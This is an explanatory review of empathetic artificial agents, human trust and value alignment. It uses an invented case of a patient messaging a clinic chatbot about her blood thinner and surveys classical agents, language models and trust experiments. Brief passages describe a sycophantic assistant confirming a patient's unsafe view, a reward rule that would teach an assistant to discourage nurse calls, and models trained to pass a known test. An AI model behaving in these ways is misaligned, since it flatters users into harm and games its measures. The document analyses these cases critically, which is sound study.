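# Empathetic artificial agents, human trust and alignment with human values

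## What does it mean to call an artificial agent empathetic, trusted or aligned?

An empathetic artificial agent is a virtual character, a robot or a language-model assistant that registers a person's situation or feelings and adapts its words or actions to them. Researchers have worked on such agents since the early 1990s, as *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) recounts. Early agents relied on faces and gestures and used very little language, but recent ones are mostly large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some researchers propose that empathetic behaviour, besides making an agent pleasant to deal with, helps people trust it and helps it act on human values. This proposal draws on psychology, philosophy, robotics and machine learning, which mean different things by "empathy", "trust" and "alignment", so readers can easily mistake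 a result about one meaning for a result about another.

An invented case helps distinguish these terms. A woman is due to have a biopsy on Thursday for a lump in her breast. At two on Monday morning, she writes to her clinic's health chatbot that she cannot sleep and is sure it is cancer, and asks whether to stop her blood thinner before the procedure. The chatbot replies that waiting for a biopsy is frightening and that many people lie awake over it. It tells her not to change her dose before speaking to the clinic and gives her the night nurse's number. She decides to follow this advice, but does not mention that she has already skipped her tablets for three days.

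### Empathy, and in which direction

The assistant counts as an empathetic agent because its reply took account of her fear as well as her question. The term does not imply that it felt anything. Psychologists have no agreed definition of empathy. In *Empathy in Virtual Agents and Robots*, Paiva, Leite and colleagues (2017) sort the definitions into those that stress an emotional response to another's state, those that stress understanding it, and those that require both.

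Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks, feels or wants. The assistant shows something like it if its reply takes into account when she wrote and how she worded her message, and treats her question about tablets as part of a larger worry. The psychologist Martin Hoffman, whose account Paiva and colleagues use, distinguishes imagining how you would feel in a situation from imagining how the other person feels in it. The second takes more mental effort. A doctor who does only the first may assume that a patient wants every survival statistic at once because the doctor would.

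Affective empathy is sharing another's feeling or being moved by it. In people, it can begin with mimicry, when an observer copies a facial expression or posture and the change in the observer's body leads to a similar feeling. This definition doesn't settle whether software could have any counterpart to this or whether it needs one to treat people well, and both questions are disputed.

Empathic concern is wanting the other person to fare well. It is close to compassion, which Masotti's *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents* describes as a response to perceived suffering that brings some motive to relieve it. Concern does not always accompany understanding or shared feeling. A swindler can read a person's fear accurately and exploit it. A patient's sister who panics along with her shares her feeling but is not much help. A nurse may badly want the patient to do well and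 still misjudge what is keeping her awake.

Perceived empathy differs from all of this. It is the degree to which people judge an agent to be empathetic, regardless of what happens inside it. Warmth, the degree to which an agent's language leads people to infer friendly intent, contributes to that judgement. A developer could probably raise both by starting every answer with a sympathetic sentence, but this would not improve the assistant's understanding of the patient.

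Empathy can be directed at people or at agents. Paiva and colleagues call the one who responds the observer and the one whose situation calls for the response the target. Their survey covers machines in both positions: agents that simulate empathy for people, and agents designed to make people feel for them. Many experiments measure only people's empathy for the agent, though this is not clear from their terminology. In *Influence of anthropomorphic agent on human empathy through games* (2022), an "empathy agent" is one that induces empathy in humans, and the experiments do not consider empathy for humans. *Changing human's impression of empathy from agent by verbalizing agent's position* (2024) likewise defines empathy as empathy toward an agent, which participants reported after reading or hearing the agent introduce itself. *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?* (2023), from the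 same line of work, describes earlier experiments by Tsumura and Yamada in which an agent disclosed things about itself to increase people's empathy for it.

*Making an agent's trust stable in a series of success and failure tasks through empathy* (2023) studies empathy in the other direction, using an agent designed to empathise with people and measuring their trust in it over five phases. The proposal needs evidence about this direction, because feeling sorry for a robot doesn't tell someone how it will respond to her own trouble. Studies of human sympathy for machines are therefore at best indirect evidence about the health assistant.

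### Trust, reliance and calibration

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trusting party, whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control them. The patient is vulnerable because she may bleed or form a clot if the assistant is wrong about the blood thinner, and at two in the morning she cannot check. Mayer and colleagues insist that predictability is not enough for trust, since employees will not risk bringing bad news to a boss who predictably punishes anyone who does.

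*Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, describes a chain in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. Trust is an attitude in this chain, and reliance, meaning what people do with an agent's advice or actions, is a behaviour. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a "willingness", which comes one step later in the chain, but for most purposes the two definitions agree. Trust is a state of the person, a willingness to depend on an agent when a bad outcome is possible. Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. The patient may doubt the advice but follow it because nobody else is awake to ask, or she may trust it completely and then take the wrong box from the shelf. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) notes that a physician who accepts the predictions of a medical AI system relies on it, but may have little or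 no trust in it. A questionnaire about trust therefore measures something different from a log of accepted advice.

Trustworthiness belongs to the agent. It consists of the qualities that make depending on it reasonable. Mayer and colleagues compared 23 earlier accounts, one of which had ten separate factors, and reduced them to three:

- Ability is competence within a particular domain. The assistant has to be right about blood thinners, and skill at booking appointments does not count towards that.
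- Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive.
- Integrity is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable. The patient might care that the clinic keeps her messages private.

Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. In an example from Mayer and colleagues, an employee might not tell her mentor about her mistakes if he is clearly skilled and honest but has no particular attachment to her, since he might use the information for the company's benefit at her expense. A well-meaning mentor who lacks ability could harm her career. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, before they know anything about the other party. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early on, and benevolence to gain influence as the two parties get to know each other.

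These are theoretical propositions about two people in an organisation, and the definition assumes that the trusted party seems to act with a will of its own, so the model needs some adjustment for software. Lee and See pair ability with performance (what the automation does), integrity with process (how it works) and benevolence with purpose (why its designers developed it). The last pairing changes the most, since on this reading what the patient takes for the assistant's kindness is at best information about the people who made it.

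Empathetic behaviour most directly affects perceived benevolence. Masotti asks the reader to imagine breaking down on a deserted road, where two strangers offer help, one with a warm smile and a concerned tone, the other with a blank face and a flat voice. He argues that most people would sooner trust the warm one, even with little evidence that that stranger can fix a car. The assistant's remark about frightening waits invites trust in the same way, though it doesn't show that the assistant knows pharmacology.

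Trust therefore needs to be calibrated, which means high where an agent is trustworthy and low where it is not. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds a system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short of them. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust can also differ in resolution, which is how far it changes when capability changes, and in functional specificity, which is how far it tracks the separate functions of a system. The patient would have high functional specificity if she trusted the assistant to find the nurse's number but not to set her dose.

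If empathy raises trust, the effect can therefore be good or bad. More trust brings a patient who wrongly dismisses a reliable assistant closer to calibration, but takes one who already trusts too much further from it. And if a sympathetic tone raises trust in good and bad assistants equally, it doesn't help patients tell them apart.

### Philosophical accounts of trust

Philosophers mostly agree that trust involves reliance, but they disagree about what else it involves. The answer determines what an empathetic agent would have to be like for trust in it to make sense.

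The simplest account of trust is the "risk-assessment" view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*. On this view, people trust someone whenever they judge the risk of relying on that person to be low, whatever that person's motives. The patient therefore trusts the assistant if she thinks its answers are usually right. This account suits engineers and fits ordinary speech. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adopts a broad use of "trust" partly because people already use the word for reliance on a system's capability. The standard objection is that the account erases the distinction between trust and mere reliance, which people care about.

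The philosopher Annette Baier drew that distinction with betrayal. She argued that a friend who lets us down may betray us, while a broken alarm clock merely disappoints us, because we depend on the friend's goodwill. In her lecture *Trust*, she describes trust as including a belief in the other's goodwill and competence. On this account, the assistant's sympathy would have to express real concern for the patient, but *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) states that AI systems, unlike clinicians, have no goodwill towards us. Some philosophers conclude that machines are the wrong sort of thing to trust. But the goodwill account has problems even for trust between humans. People trust strangers without assuming any goodwill, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her.

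The political theorist Russell Hardin based trustworthiness on self-interest rather than goodwill. In his view, a trustworthy person makes the other's interests part of their own because they want the relationship to continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants them near him for his sexual daydreams. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Something similar could be true of a company that makes its chatbot kind to keep subscribers. Masotti makes this point about Replika, a companion app.

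Another account bases trust on shared values, so that the trusted party is reliable because it cares about the same things as the person trusting it. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019) gives the example of a client who can trust an architect to deliver a beautiful design because both value beauty. On this account, sympathy is relevant only if it reflects, or leads to, agreement about what matters. Researchers classify shared values differently. Mayer and colleagues treat value congruence as close to integrity, whereas Lee and See put it under purpose and describe benevolence itself as an alignment of motives. Two experiments on "benevolence" may therefore be measuring different things.

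*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) describes a "duality of trust" in which people trust or rely on a technology and also trust its supplier. A patient may have good reason to trust her clinic but little reason to trust the software it bought, or the reverse.

### Alignment, and with whom

Value alignment means that an agent's behaviour promotes what the people concerned value. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) analyses 172 articles and finds the definitions in them diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. It defines alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents that must express abstract values in varied contexts and balance the conflicting demands of different groups' values.

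An assistant can serve the values of its user, of other people its behaviour affects, or of society at large, so calling it "aligned" is incomplete without specifying whose values it is aligned with. In the clinic, these values conflict. The patient wants reassurance, but she also wants to live. Her husband, who would look after her if she had a stroke, wants someone to know about the tablets. The clinic and the public that funds it want the night nurse free for emergencies. Value similarity is a narrower concept than alignment. It is how closely an agent's priorities match one person's, either as measured or as that person perceives the match. An assistant whose priorities closely match the patient's could still serve her husband badly.

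Even with a single user, an assistant can agree with her and still act against her values. Suppose she had written that she was sure stopping the tablets was safe. An assistant that confirmed this to please her would show sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's view even when it is wrong. It would also put her health at risk, which she values far more than being right.

One of several ways engineers can put values into a system is through a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what an agent does or brings about. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error to maximize the total of those numbers over time. What it learns depends on the rule, so if the clinic gives a point for every conversation that ends without a call to the nurse, it will tend to get an assistant that discourages calls.

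Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from their choices by looking for a reward function under which those choices would be sensible. A patient who has skipped her tablets for three days may fear bleeding more than a clot, may have misread a leaflet, or may have been too frightened to think about it. Her behaviour fits all three explanations, so the method needs assumptions about how people choose and what they believe. Cognitive empathy might plausibly help here. McKinlay and colleagues suggest that one common definition of alignment, the coordination of human and machine objectives, stems from an influential paper on a cooperative version of the technique.

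Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples or human ratings to change its behaviour. Developers can use it to make replies warmer or more accurate. The model learns the behaviour that the examples show or that raters reward, so raters who like agreement may teach it to be sycophantic.

### The proposal as four links

With these terms in hand, the proposal comes to four causal claims:

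1. Empathetic behaviour raises people's trust in an agent.
2. Empathy improves the agent's alignment with what people value.
3. Alignment raises trust.
4. Trust leads people to disclose more, and what they disclose helps the agent learn their values.

Paiva and colleagues report studies in which empathetic agents and robots gained more trust. *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2023) argues that an artificial moral intelligence would need empathy because moral decision-making requires it. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* considers it reasonable to assume that people are more likely to trust those who share their values. The mentor example in Mayer and colleagues' model suggests a parallel for disclosure, but it is a thought experiment about employees and their managers.

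Any one of the four claims can be false while the others are true. If all four held, they would form a loop. The patient would feel comforted and mention the missed tablets, and perhaps her dread of bleeding. The assistant would respond to what she cares about, and she would trust it more and tell it more.

A patient may find sympathy from a machine hollow and trust it less for trying, even though it understood her perfectly and would have earned her trust with a plain answer. Or the sympathy may win her trust without improving alignment, because the clinic's reward function still favours short conversations. Alignment may also reduce trust, since an assistant that acts on her wish to stay alive has to contradict her when she wants permission to stop taking her tablets, and she may resent it. Trust may not lead her to disclose more, because she may trust the assistant so fully that she sees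 no need to explain herself. Even if she tells it everything, the system may keep no record of it and learn nothing.

The loop can also operate when empathy and agreement are only apparent, because the patient responds to what she perceives. A sycophantic assistant can give both impressions, and she would then trust it more and disclose more while it served her no better. Mayer and colleagues' worry about the less benevolent manager applies here, since whoever runs the assistant also receives what she discloses and may use it in ways she would not accept.

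## How is an agent made to behave empathetically, and how is its empathy measured?

Engineers have built empathetic agents in two ways. In the older design, they write separate components to recognise an emotion, work out its cause and choose a response. In the newer one, they train a language model on huge amounts of text and then adjust the kind of reply it tends to give. A patient writing to a clinic's chatbot probably could not tell which design it used.

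### From ELIZA to virtual characters

ELIZA, the best-known ancestor of these agents, had no means of handling emotion, yet people wanted to confide in it. Joseph Weizenbaum developed it at MIT between 1964 and 1966, and IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes it as the first program designed explicitly for interaction with humans. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explains that key words in a sentence trigger rules that take the sentence apart, and that further rules build a reply from the pieces. A rule of this sort could turn "I am sure it is cancer" into "How long have you been sure it is cancer?", and it would treat "I am sure it is Tuesday" the same way.

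In the 1990s Rosalind Picard, also at MIT, coined the term "affective computing" for research on machines that recognise, express or respond to emotion. Around the same time, Cynthia Breazeal's robot Kismet responded to people with posture, tone of voice and facial expression, but no words. Virtual characters that could hold a limited conversation came later. Lim and Yalçin single out the Sensitive Artificial Listener, which responded to a user's speech and video with facial and verbal feedback in real time. Users preferred it to a version with an expressionless voice and face.

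### The classical design, step by step

Paiva and colleagues divide the work of an empathetic agent into three processes: a mechanism that produces an empathic emotion, a modulation that sets its strength, and a response. The mechanism involves both detecting cues and interpreting them, so in practice there are four steps. Suppose the patient writes, "I can't sleep. I'm sure it's cancer. Should I stop my blood thinner before Thursday?"

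The agent first detects cues from the user. If the user types, it has only the user's words and the time of day. With a camera it could also track facial action units, a standard catalogue of small muscle movements in the face, and with a microphone it could track pitch and pauses. *Modeling Empathy* (Yalçın and DiPaola, 2019) compares many of these systems and finds a wide range of inputs. An agent that accompanied people through a job interview measured skin conductivity and muscle activity, while another system simply asked users how they felt. A blackjack-playing agent by Brave and colleagues reacted only to how the user was doing in the game and did not detect emotion, which matters because researchers often cite it as evidence that empathy raises trust.

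Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so the definition does not cover software that analyzes only the content of typed messages.

Next, the agent infers the emotion and its cause. Most classical agents rely on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions result from how a person evaluates an event against their goals. The program might store the goal "stay alive", the event "biopsy on Thursday" and the expectation of a bad result, and infer from these that the patient is afraid. In a formal model by Ochs and colleagues, each emotion has a type, an intensity, a target, a triggering event and an intention that the event affects. Filling in these details separates the patient's fear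 of cancer from her worry about the tablets, which need different answers.

Yalçın and DiPaola point out that agents by Rodrigues and colleagues appraised a situation using their own goals and beliefs instead of the other party's, like the doctor who imagines only how he himself would feel. To do better, the program needs a model of this particular patient, who may fear bleeding more than most people do. Yalçın and DiPaola wrote in 2019 that it was unclear how to achieve this in a computer. The program also could not infer the three days of missed tablets from her message.

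The third step adjusts the response to the context and the relationship. Psychologists have found that people's empathy varies with how strong the other person's emotion is, how close they are to that person, the situation, and their own mood and personality. The philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont and the neuroscientist Tania Singer remark that without such variation we would live in "permanent emotional turmoil". Boukricha and colleagues built some of these factors into a virtual character called EMMA, which had values between 0 and 1 for how much it liked the other party and how well it knew them. The designers apparently fixed those values beforehand, and only the character's mood changed during an interaction.

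Software does not need to limit its empathy to protect itself from emotional turmoil. People empathise more with friends and with those who resemble them, and an agent whose empathy depends on a numeric score for how much it likes the user copies that bias. A clinic would not want this, because a new patient deserves as much attention as a familiar one. Adjusting empathy to the situation is easier to defend. A virtual character called MAX cheered when its human opponent won a game, and users found this odd. Paiva and colleagues report that MAX's empathic displays in a competitive card game caused more stress than a version without them. However, Lim and Yalçin note that users found MAX most irritating when it showed no emotions, and that a calming gesture from MAX reduced their negative feelings. In a clinic, the right adjustment is probably a short, calm answer that puts the medical instruction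 where the patient will see it.

Finally, the agent expresses its response through words, a face, a tone of voice or an action. Designers often borrow the psychologist Mark Davis's distinction between parallel empathy, which matches the other person's emotion, and reactive empathy, which responds with a different one. Matching someone's sadness may comfort them, but matching this patient's fear would make the assistant seem frightened too, so she needs a reactive response and the night nurse's number.

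### A working example

Yalçın and DiPaola's own model has three layers. They took the arrangement from the primatologist Frans de Waal, who compares empathy to a Russian doll in which the later, more complex abilities enclose the earlier, simpler ones. The innermost layer recognises, represents and expresses emotions. The middle layer handles regulation, which covers mood, personality and relationships, and the outermost layer handles appraisal and perspective-taking. Each layer uses what the inner ones have processed. An agent with only the innermost layer can mirror a person, but it needs the middle layer to show concern and the outermost layer to give help that fits the person's circumstances.

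In *Evaluating Levels of Emotional Contagion with an Embodied Conversational Agent*, Yalçın and DiPaola (2019) built and tested the centre by itself. Their agent is an animated character on a video call. A perceptual module processes the webcam and microphone signals, a controller decides whether the agent should be listening, thinking, speaking or waiting, and a third module prepares the movements and speech. While a person talks, the agent can listen in three ways:

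- It nods when the speaker pauses, and does nothing else.
- It nods and mimics, copying the speaker's facial muscle movements directly onto its own face. It never works out which emotion they express, so its spoken reply has to be neutral, such as "I understand".
- It nods and matches. It first classifies the speaker's emotion, then shows its own expression for that emotion and picks a suitable sentence, such as "I am sorry to hear that" for a sad story.

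The mimicking version would have failed the patient because it could not properly show fear, surprise or disgust. The designers had switched off three of its mouth movements to stop it from copying her lip movements as she spoke. The matching version can show fear because it works from the emotion category, but it does not regulate its response, so it would show her fear in return for her own.

Yalçın and DiPaola recorded the agent listening to a student's stories and recruited 84 people online, across three studies, to judge the recordings using an adapted Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, with totals from −32 to +32. In the first study, where the agent only listened, the average score was −5.5 for nodding alone, 5.2 for mimicry and 8.2 for matching. Mimicry and matching both scored significantly higher than nodding, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Adding the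 spoken replies made no significant difference for simple stories, with mimicry at 7.6 and matching at 9.5.

The scores differed only when the stories became complicated. In one story, where the student moved from excitement about a new dog through disgust and worry to happiness, matching scored 7.2 and mimicry 0.8. The researchers suggest that the mimicking agent kept a facial expression that no longer suited the story as a whole, and some judges called the agent "confused" or "indifferent". The two versions also said different things, so the experiment doesn't show whether the face or the words caused the difference.

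For simple stories, judges could not reliably distinguish an agent that had classified the speaker's emotion from one that had copied muscle movements. Perceived empathy is a poor measure of what an agent has inferred about a person unless the situation is hard enough for shallow methods to fail. Each of the later studies had only 24 judges, so this result is only suggestive, and it concerns an agent with just the innermost of the three layers. Yalçın and DiPaola complain in their review that researchers tend to call any system that responds to emotional signals empathic, and that few had implemented all three layers.

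### Language models

A language model has no such sequence of steps. It splits the patient's message into text fragments, computes the probability of each possible next fragment, selects one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Developers don't build a component that stores "fear, high, caused by biopsy". The network's internal activity may well represent such information, but researchers have to look for it after training.

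The sympathetic sentence at the start of the reply could have come from the original training text, in which people often answer frightened messages with sympathy. It could also have come from examples of empathetic replies that developers added. Rashkin and colleagues, whose work Yalçın and DiPaola describe, collected about 25,000 conversations with empathetic listeners and fine-tuned an existing dialogue model on them. Crowd workers judged the model's replies more empathetic after the fine-tuning.

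Empathetic behavior can also come from preference training, which fine-tunes the model on raters' choices between alternative replies. If raters prefer replies that acknowledge feelings, the model will acknowledge feelings more often, including in situations where the raters never checked whether this helped. Developers may also train a persona, a consistent character such as a patient and friendly assistant, by rewarding replies that fit it. However, training for warmth can make answers less accurate. Finally, the clinic places written instructions, called a prompt, before every conversation. It could change the assistant's manner in an afternoon by adding "acknowledge the patient's feelings before answering".

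Lim and Yalçin observe that language models produce impressive linguistic empathy but often lack the control and theoretical grounding of classical agents. If a classical agent offered the patient condolences for a death that hadn't happened, an engineer could check whether detection or appraisal had gone wrong. With a language model, the engineer changes the prompt or the training and tests again. But a language model can respond to almost anything she writes. Where a classical agent could only say "I am sorry to hear that", the model may connect her sleeplessness with the biopsy and treat the tablets as a separate, urgent question, even though no one wrote a rule for blood thinners.

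### What the measures miss

The most direct way to measure an agent's empathy is to ask the people it talks to whether they felt understood, since only they know. Health services already use questionnaires for this, such as the CARE measure, in which patients rate a consultation on ten items. But these ratings measure perceived empathy, which a pleasant face or an agreeable answer may raise. A patient could feel fully understood by an assistant that had not detected that she had stopped taking her tablets.

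Outsiders can rate the same exchange from a transcript or video. This is inexpensive and lets many judges compare replies without knowing who or what wrote them. However, the judges have to guess how a reply would feel to someone who is frightened, and their guesses depend on who they are.

Yalçın (2019), in *Evaluating Empathy in Artificial Agents*, warns that the scales psychologists use to measure empathy in people do not transfer straightforwardly to machines, though using one seems more rigorous than asking a single question. Most of these scales ask people to describe themselves. A language model can fill in a questionnaire about whether other people's misfortunes upset it, but its answers may show only how people write about such things. Yalçın and DiPaola avoided this problem by having onlookers fill in the Toronto questionnaire about the agent. The result was still a rating by outsiders,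 though longer than a single question, and a scale validated for self-description is not necessarily valid when someone else completes it.

Emotion-recognition tests score an agent on how many emotions it identifies correctly in labelled faces, voices or texts. These scores are less objective than they appear because the labels are often someone's judgement. People's expressions also do not always match their feelings. Even a high score does not show how the agent will use the information, since software could correctly detect a patient's fear and respond by selling her life insurance.

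A behavioural test measures what the agent does. For the clinic, a good one might use a hundred messages from worried patients, some of whom face a danger they don't mention, and count how often the assistant asks about missed doses or calls the nurse. This comes closest to the definition of an empathetic agent, which has to adapt its actions to a person's situation. But the testers must decide beforehand what a good response is, and developers can train a model to pass a known test. The test also doesn't show whether the patients felt any better. Some studies measure how long people keep interacting with an agent, which is also behaviour but mainly indicates engagement.

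Yalçın and DiPaola recommend testing each component before testing the whole agent, because an agent that misjudges why someone is upset may simply have misread the person's face. This is good advice for the classical design, but a language model has no separate components to test in this way, which is one reason researchers rely so heavily on ratings of its finished replies.

### Chatbots compared with clinicians

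The widely repeated finding that chatbots are more empathetic than doctors comes from ratings by outsiders. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, October 2025), a review in the *British Medical Bulletin*, found 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared replies from language models with replies from doctors, nurses and other staff. All the studies started from material that real patients had produced. In 13 of the 15, raters judged at least one chatbot significantly more empathetic. The other two were both about dermatology.

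Howcroft and colleagues then combined 13 of the studies, all of which used ChatGPT. This pool differs slightly from the earlier 13 because it includes one of the dermatology studies and omits an oncology study that favoured the chatbots. The pooled standardised mean difference (the gap between the average ratings divided by their spread) was 0.87 in favour of ChatGPT (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). They translate this as a 73% chance that raters would find a ChatGPT reply more empathetic than a practitioner's, or a difference of about two points on a ten-point scale.

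That is a large effect, but its size varied widely between studies, from −0.99 for dermatology questions to 2.08 for patient complaints. I², a standard estimate of the share of variation not due to chance, was 97%, so the average does not reliably predict the effect in any particular clinic. GPT-4 did well, with a pooled difference of 1.03 across nine studies. The older GPT-3.5 had a pooled difference of 0.51, with a confidence interval that included zero.

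All 15 studies used written answers, and none had the patients who asked the questions rate the empathy of the replies. In a study set at a hospital reception, patients spoke and heard the replies, but the raters judged empathy from the transcript. Raters included health professionals, students, laypeople, and patients standing in for those who had asked the questions.

The ratings depend on which of these groups does the judging. In a study of questions about lupus, patients rated ChatGPT's English answers well above the rheumatologists' answers, while specialists saw no significant difference. For the Chinese answers, the specialists rated ChatGPT significantly higher, but the patients did not.

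The choice of measure may also affect the results. Fourteen of the studies used unvalidated measures, most often a single question with a five-point scale. The one exception used the CARE measure and found a difference of 0.15, the smallest of all the results that favoured a chatbot. The effect may therefore be smaller when measured with a validated instrument, but the only evidence for this is that one study, which used GPT-3.5 and only four patient emails.

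Length is another possible explanation. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full answers did better than those of the surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief answers did not differ significantly from theirs. A busy clinician has time for only a few lines, while a chatbot can easily write several paragraphs. Patients may reasonably value the longer reply, but they would partly be valuing the time available to write it, which clinics could also give their staff.

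The human side of the comparison was often weak too. Only two of the studies had clinicians reply to their own patients with access to the patients' records. Four took their questions from Reddit. In one of these, the source of the field's best-known figures, raters called 45.1% of chatbot replies empathetic but only 4.6% of physicians' replies. How doctors answer strangers on a forum in their spare time is a poor guide to how they answer patients they know.

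Nearly all the raters were also unaware of who had written each reply. This is good experimental practice, but the clinic's patient knows she is writing to a chatbot. Howcroft and colleagues cite a study of online emotional support in which readers rated AI-assisted replies as more empathetic, but the advantage disappeared once they learned that AI had been involved. Newer systems may do better or worse. OpenAI claims that GPT-4.5 has greater emotional intelligence and that ChatGPT's voice mode can pick up non-verbal cues, but none of the 15 studies tested either system.

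The ratings show that ChatGPT could write replies that outsiders found more sympathetic than those of hurried or distant professionals. They do not support the broader inference by Howcroft and colleagues that written exchanges with AI are unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy. Outsiders would probably rate the reply about the blood thinner highly, and they could not know about the missed tablets.

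## Do people trust an agent more when it behaves empathetically?

People tend to give higher trust ratings to an agent that responds to someone's feelings. The effect is modest in studies that report its size, and it can reverse. It depends on whose situation the agent responds to and whether the agent reads that situation correctly. How well the agent does its job affects trust far more.

### Concern for the user

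In *Computers that care*, Brave, Nass and Hutchinson (2005) tested how people responded to two kinds of emotion in a blackjack-playing character. Empathic emotion was about how the user was doing, and self-oriented emotion was about how the character itself was doing. The researchers divided 96 people into eight groups, varying gender and whether the character expressed one kind of emotion, both or neither. Users rated the empathic character as more likeable, caring and trustworthy, and felt more supported by it. Self-oriented emotion had no such effect.

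The second result shows that the emotion had to concern the user, which rules out the explanation that any display of emotion makes a character seem alive and therefore trustworthy. With 48 people on each side of the comparison, a difference has to reach roughly 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the measured effect was probably not tiny, though small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it. Because the character only followed the user's luck at cards, the result is about expressed concern rather than understanding.

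Johanson and colleagues showed people videos of a healthcare robot talking to a patient. The robot's sympathetic statements raised viewers' trust and satisfaction and lowered their distrust, according to the summary in *Making an agent's trust stable in a series of success and failure*. Birmingham and colleagues found that affective empathy had a stronger effect on trust than cognitive empathy, as cited in Tsumura and Yamada (2025), *The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust*. This complicates the proposal as a whole, because an agent needs to understand a patient to act on what she values, but claiming to share her feelings may be a better way to win her trust.

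### Trust across successes and failures

Takahiro Tsumura and Seiji Yamada have run several experiments on empathy and trust, which differ in who empathises with whom. In *Making an agent's trust stable in a series of success and failure*, they varied the agent's behaviour as 198 people watched videos of an animated robot naming the animals in pictures, three pictures to a round. The robot got every picture right in rounds 1, 3 and 5 and every picture wrong in rounds 2 and 4. For half the viewers, it also gestured with joy and spoke confidently after a success, and looked disappointed and made excuses after a failure. After each round, viewers rated how well eleven words such as "reliable", "skilled" and "comfortable" described the robot, for a total between 11 and 77.

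| Round | Robot's answers | Average trust with the display | Average trust without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all correct | 56.3 | 57.7 |
| 2 | all wrong | 26.9 | 21.9 |
| 3 | all correct | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| 4 | all wrong | 30.5 | 25.2 |
| 5 | all correct | 53.8 | 57.9 |

On average over the five rounds, the display made no difference to trust. It raised trust by about five points after each failure (0.45 standard deviations) and lowered it by about four points after the later successes (a little over 0.3 standard deviations). The difference in round 1 could easily be due to chance. By comparison, a round of wrong answers lowered trust by between 27 and 36 points.

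Tsumura and Yamada conclude that empathy stabilises trust and so protects people from trusting too much or too little. This is plausible in part, because the robot named nine of fifteen animals correctly, and someone who knew that would not swing between almost complete trust and almost none. But the display carried no information about the robot's accuracy. The ratings were steadier because viewers responded less to what they had just seen, which Lee and See would call lower resolution. Alternatively, viewers may have found it boastful for a robot to celebrate recognising an animal, which would explain the lower trust after successes without any stabilising effect.

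The robot's behaviour may also not have been empathy at all. The researchers meant it to empathise with people, but it expressed joy and disappointment about its own score, and that kind of emotion did not increase trust in the blackjack experiment. Viewers rated the expressive robot as more empathetic, at 29.9 against 26.9 on a scale from 12 to 60, but both scores are well below the midpoint of 36, so viewers found neither robot very empathetic.

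In their 2025 paper, Tsumura and Yamada say the earlier experiment showed that trust was more likely to recover when empathic behaviour followed a failure. The averages don't support this. The empathic display reduced the fall in trust, but between rounds 2 and 3 trust rose by 30 points with the display and by 39 without it.

### Claiming to be a partner, or to have helped

*Changing human's impression of empathy from agent by verbalizing agent's position* reports an experiment that varied what a robot tutor said, but not how empathetically it behaved. In a silent video with text messages, the robot introduced itself, talked about one of six topics, such as its work or its looks, and finally presented itself as the viewer's competitor or partner. The 564 participants then rated their trust in the robot, their own empathy for it and its ability to empathise with them.

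Neither the topic nor the claimed relationship affected trust. Viewers thought the self-declared partner was slightly more capable of empathy than the competitor, by about 0.19 standard deviations, but on average they trusted the two almost equally. Given the number of participants, the claimed relationship is unlikely to have changed trust by more than about 0.17 standard deviations in either direction. This is weak evidence against a link between perceived empathy and trust, because such a small change in perceived empathy would have had little effect on trust even if the two were closely linked. The result is stronger evidence that an agent gains little trust by declaring itself a partner before it has done anything.

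In their 2025 experiment, Tsumura and Yamada gave 392 people 50 seconds to type 150 random letters, a target that nobody had reached in an earlier study. Half of the participants then read that a green animated character had typed the rest for them, and all of them received a short message of encouragement from the character. The experiment varied whether the agent claimed to help, not whether it behaved empathetically. "Empathy" here means the participants' empathy for the agent, whatever the agent's own capacities.

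Trust rose in both groups, by 10.2 points among those who had received help and by 7.9 among the others, on a scale from 0 to 77. Afterwards, trust in the helpful character was about 0.22 standard deviations higher. Most of the rise therefore did not come from being helped, and probably came from watching the characters clear the letters faster than a person could. People's empathy for the character held steady if it said it had helped and fell slightly otherwise. Tsumura and Yamada suggest that goodwill spread to similar-looking characters, but they only asked about a green one, so the experiment can't show this directly.

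Another study by Tsumura and Yamada (2025), *IKEA effect and empathy for robots*, is even less relevant to this question. Participants assembled a Lego robot, and the study measured how much they empathised with it. The robot did not respond to anyone's feelings.

### When the sympathy is wrong

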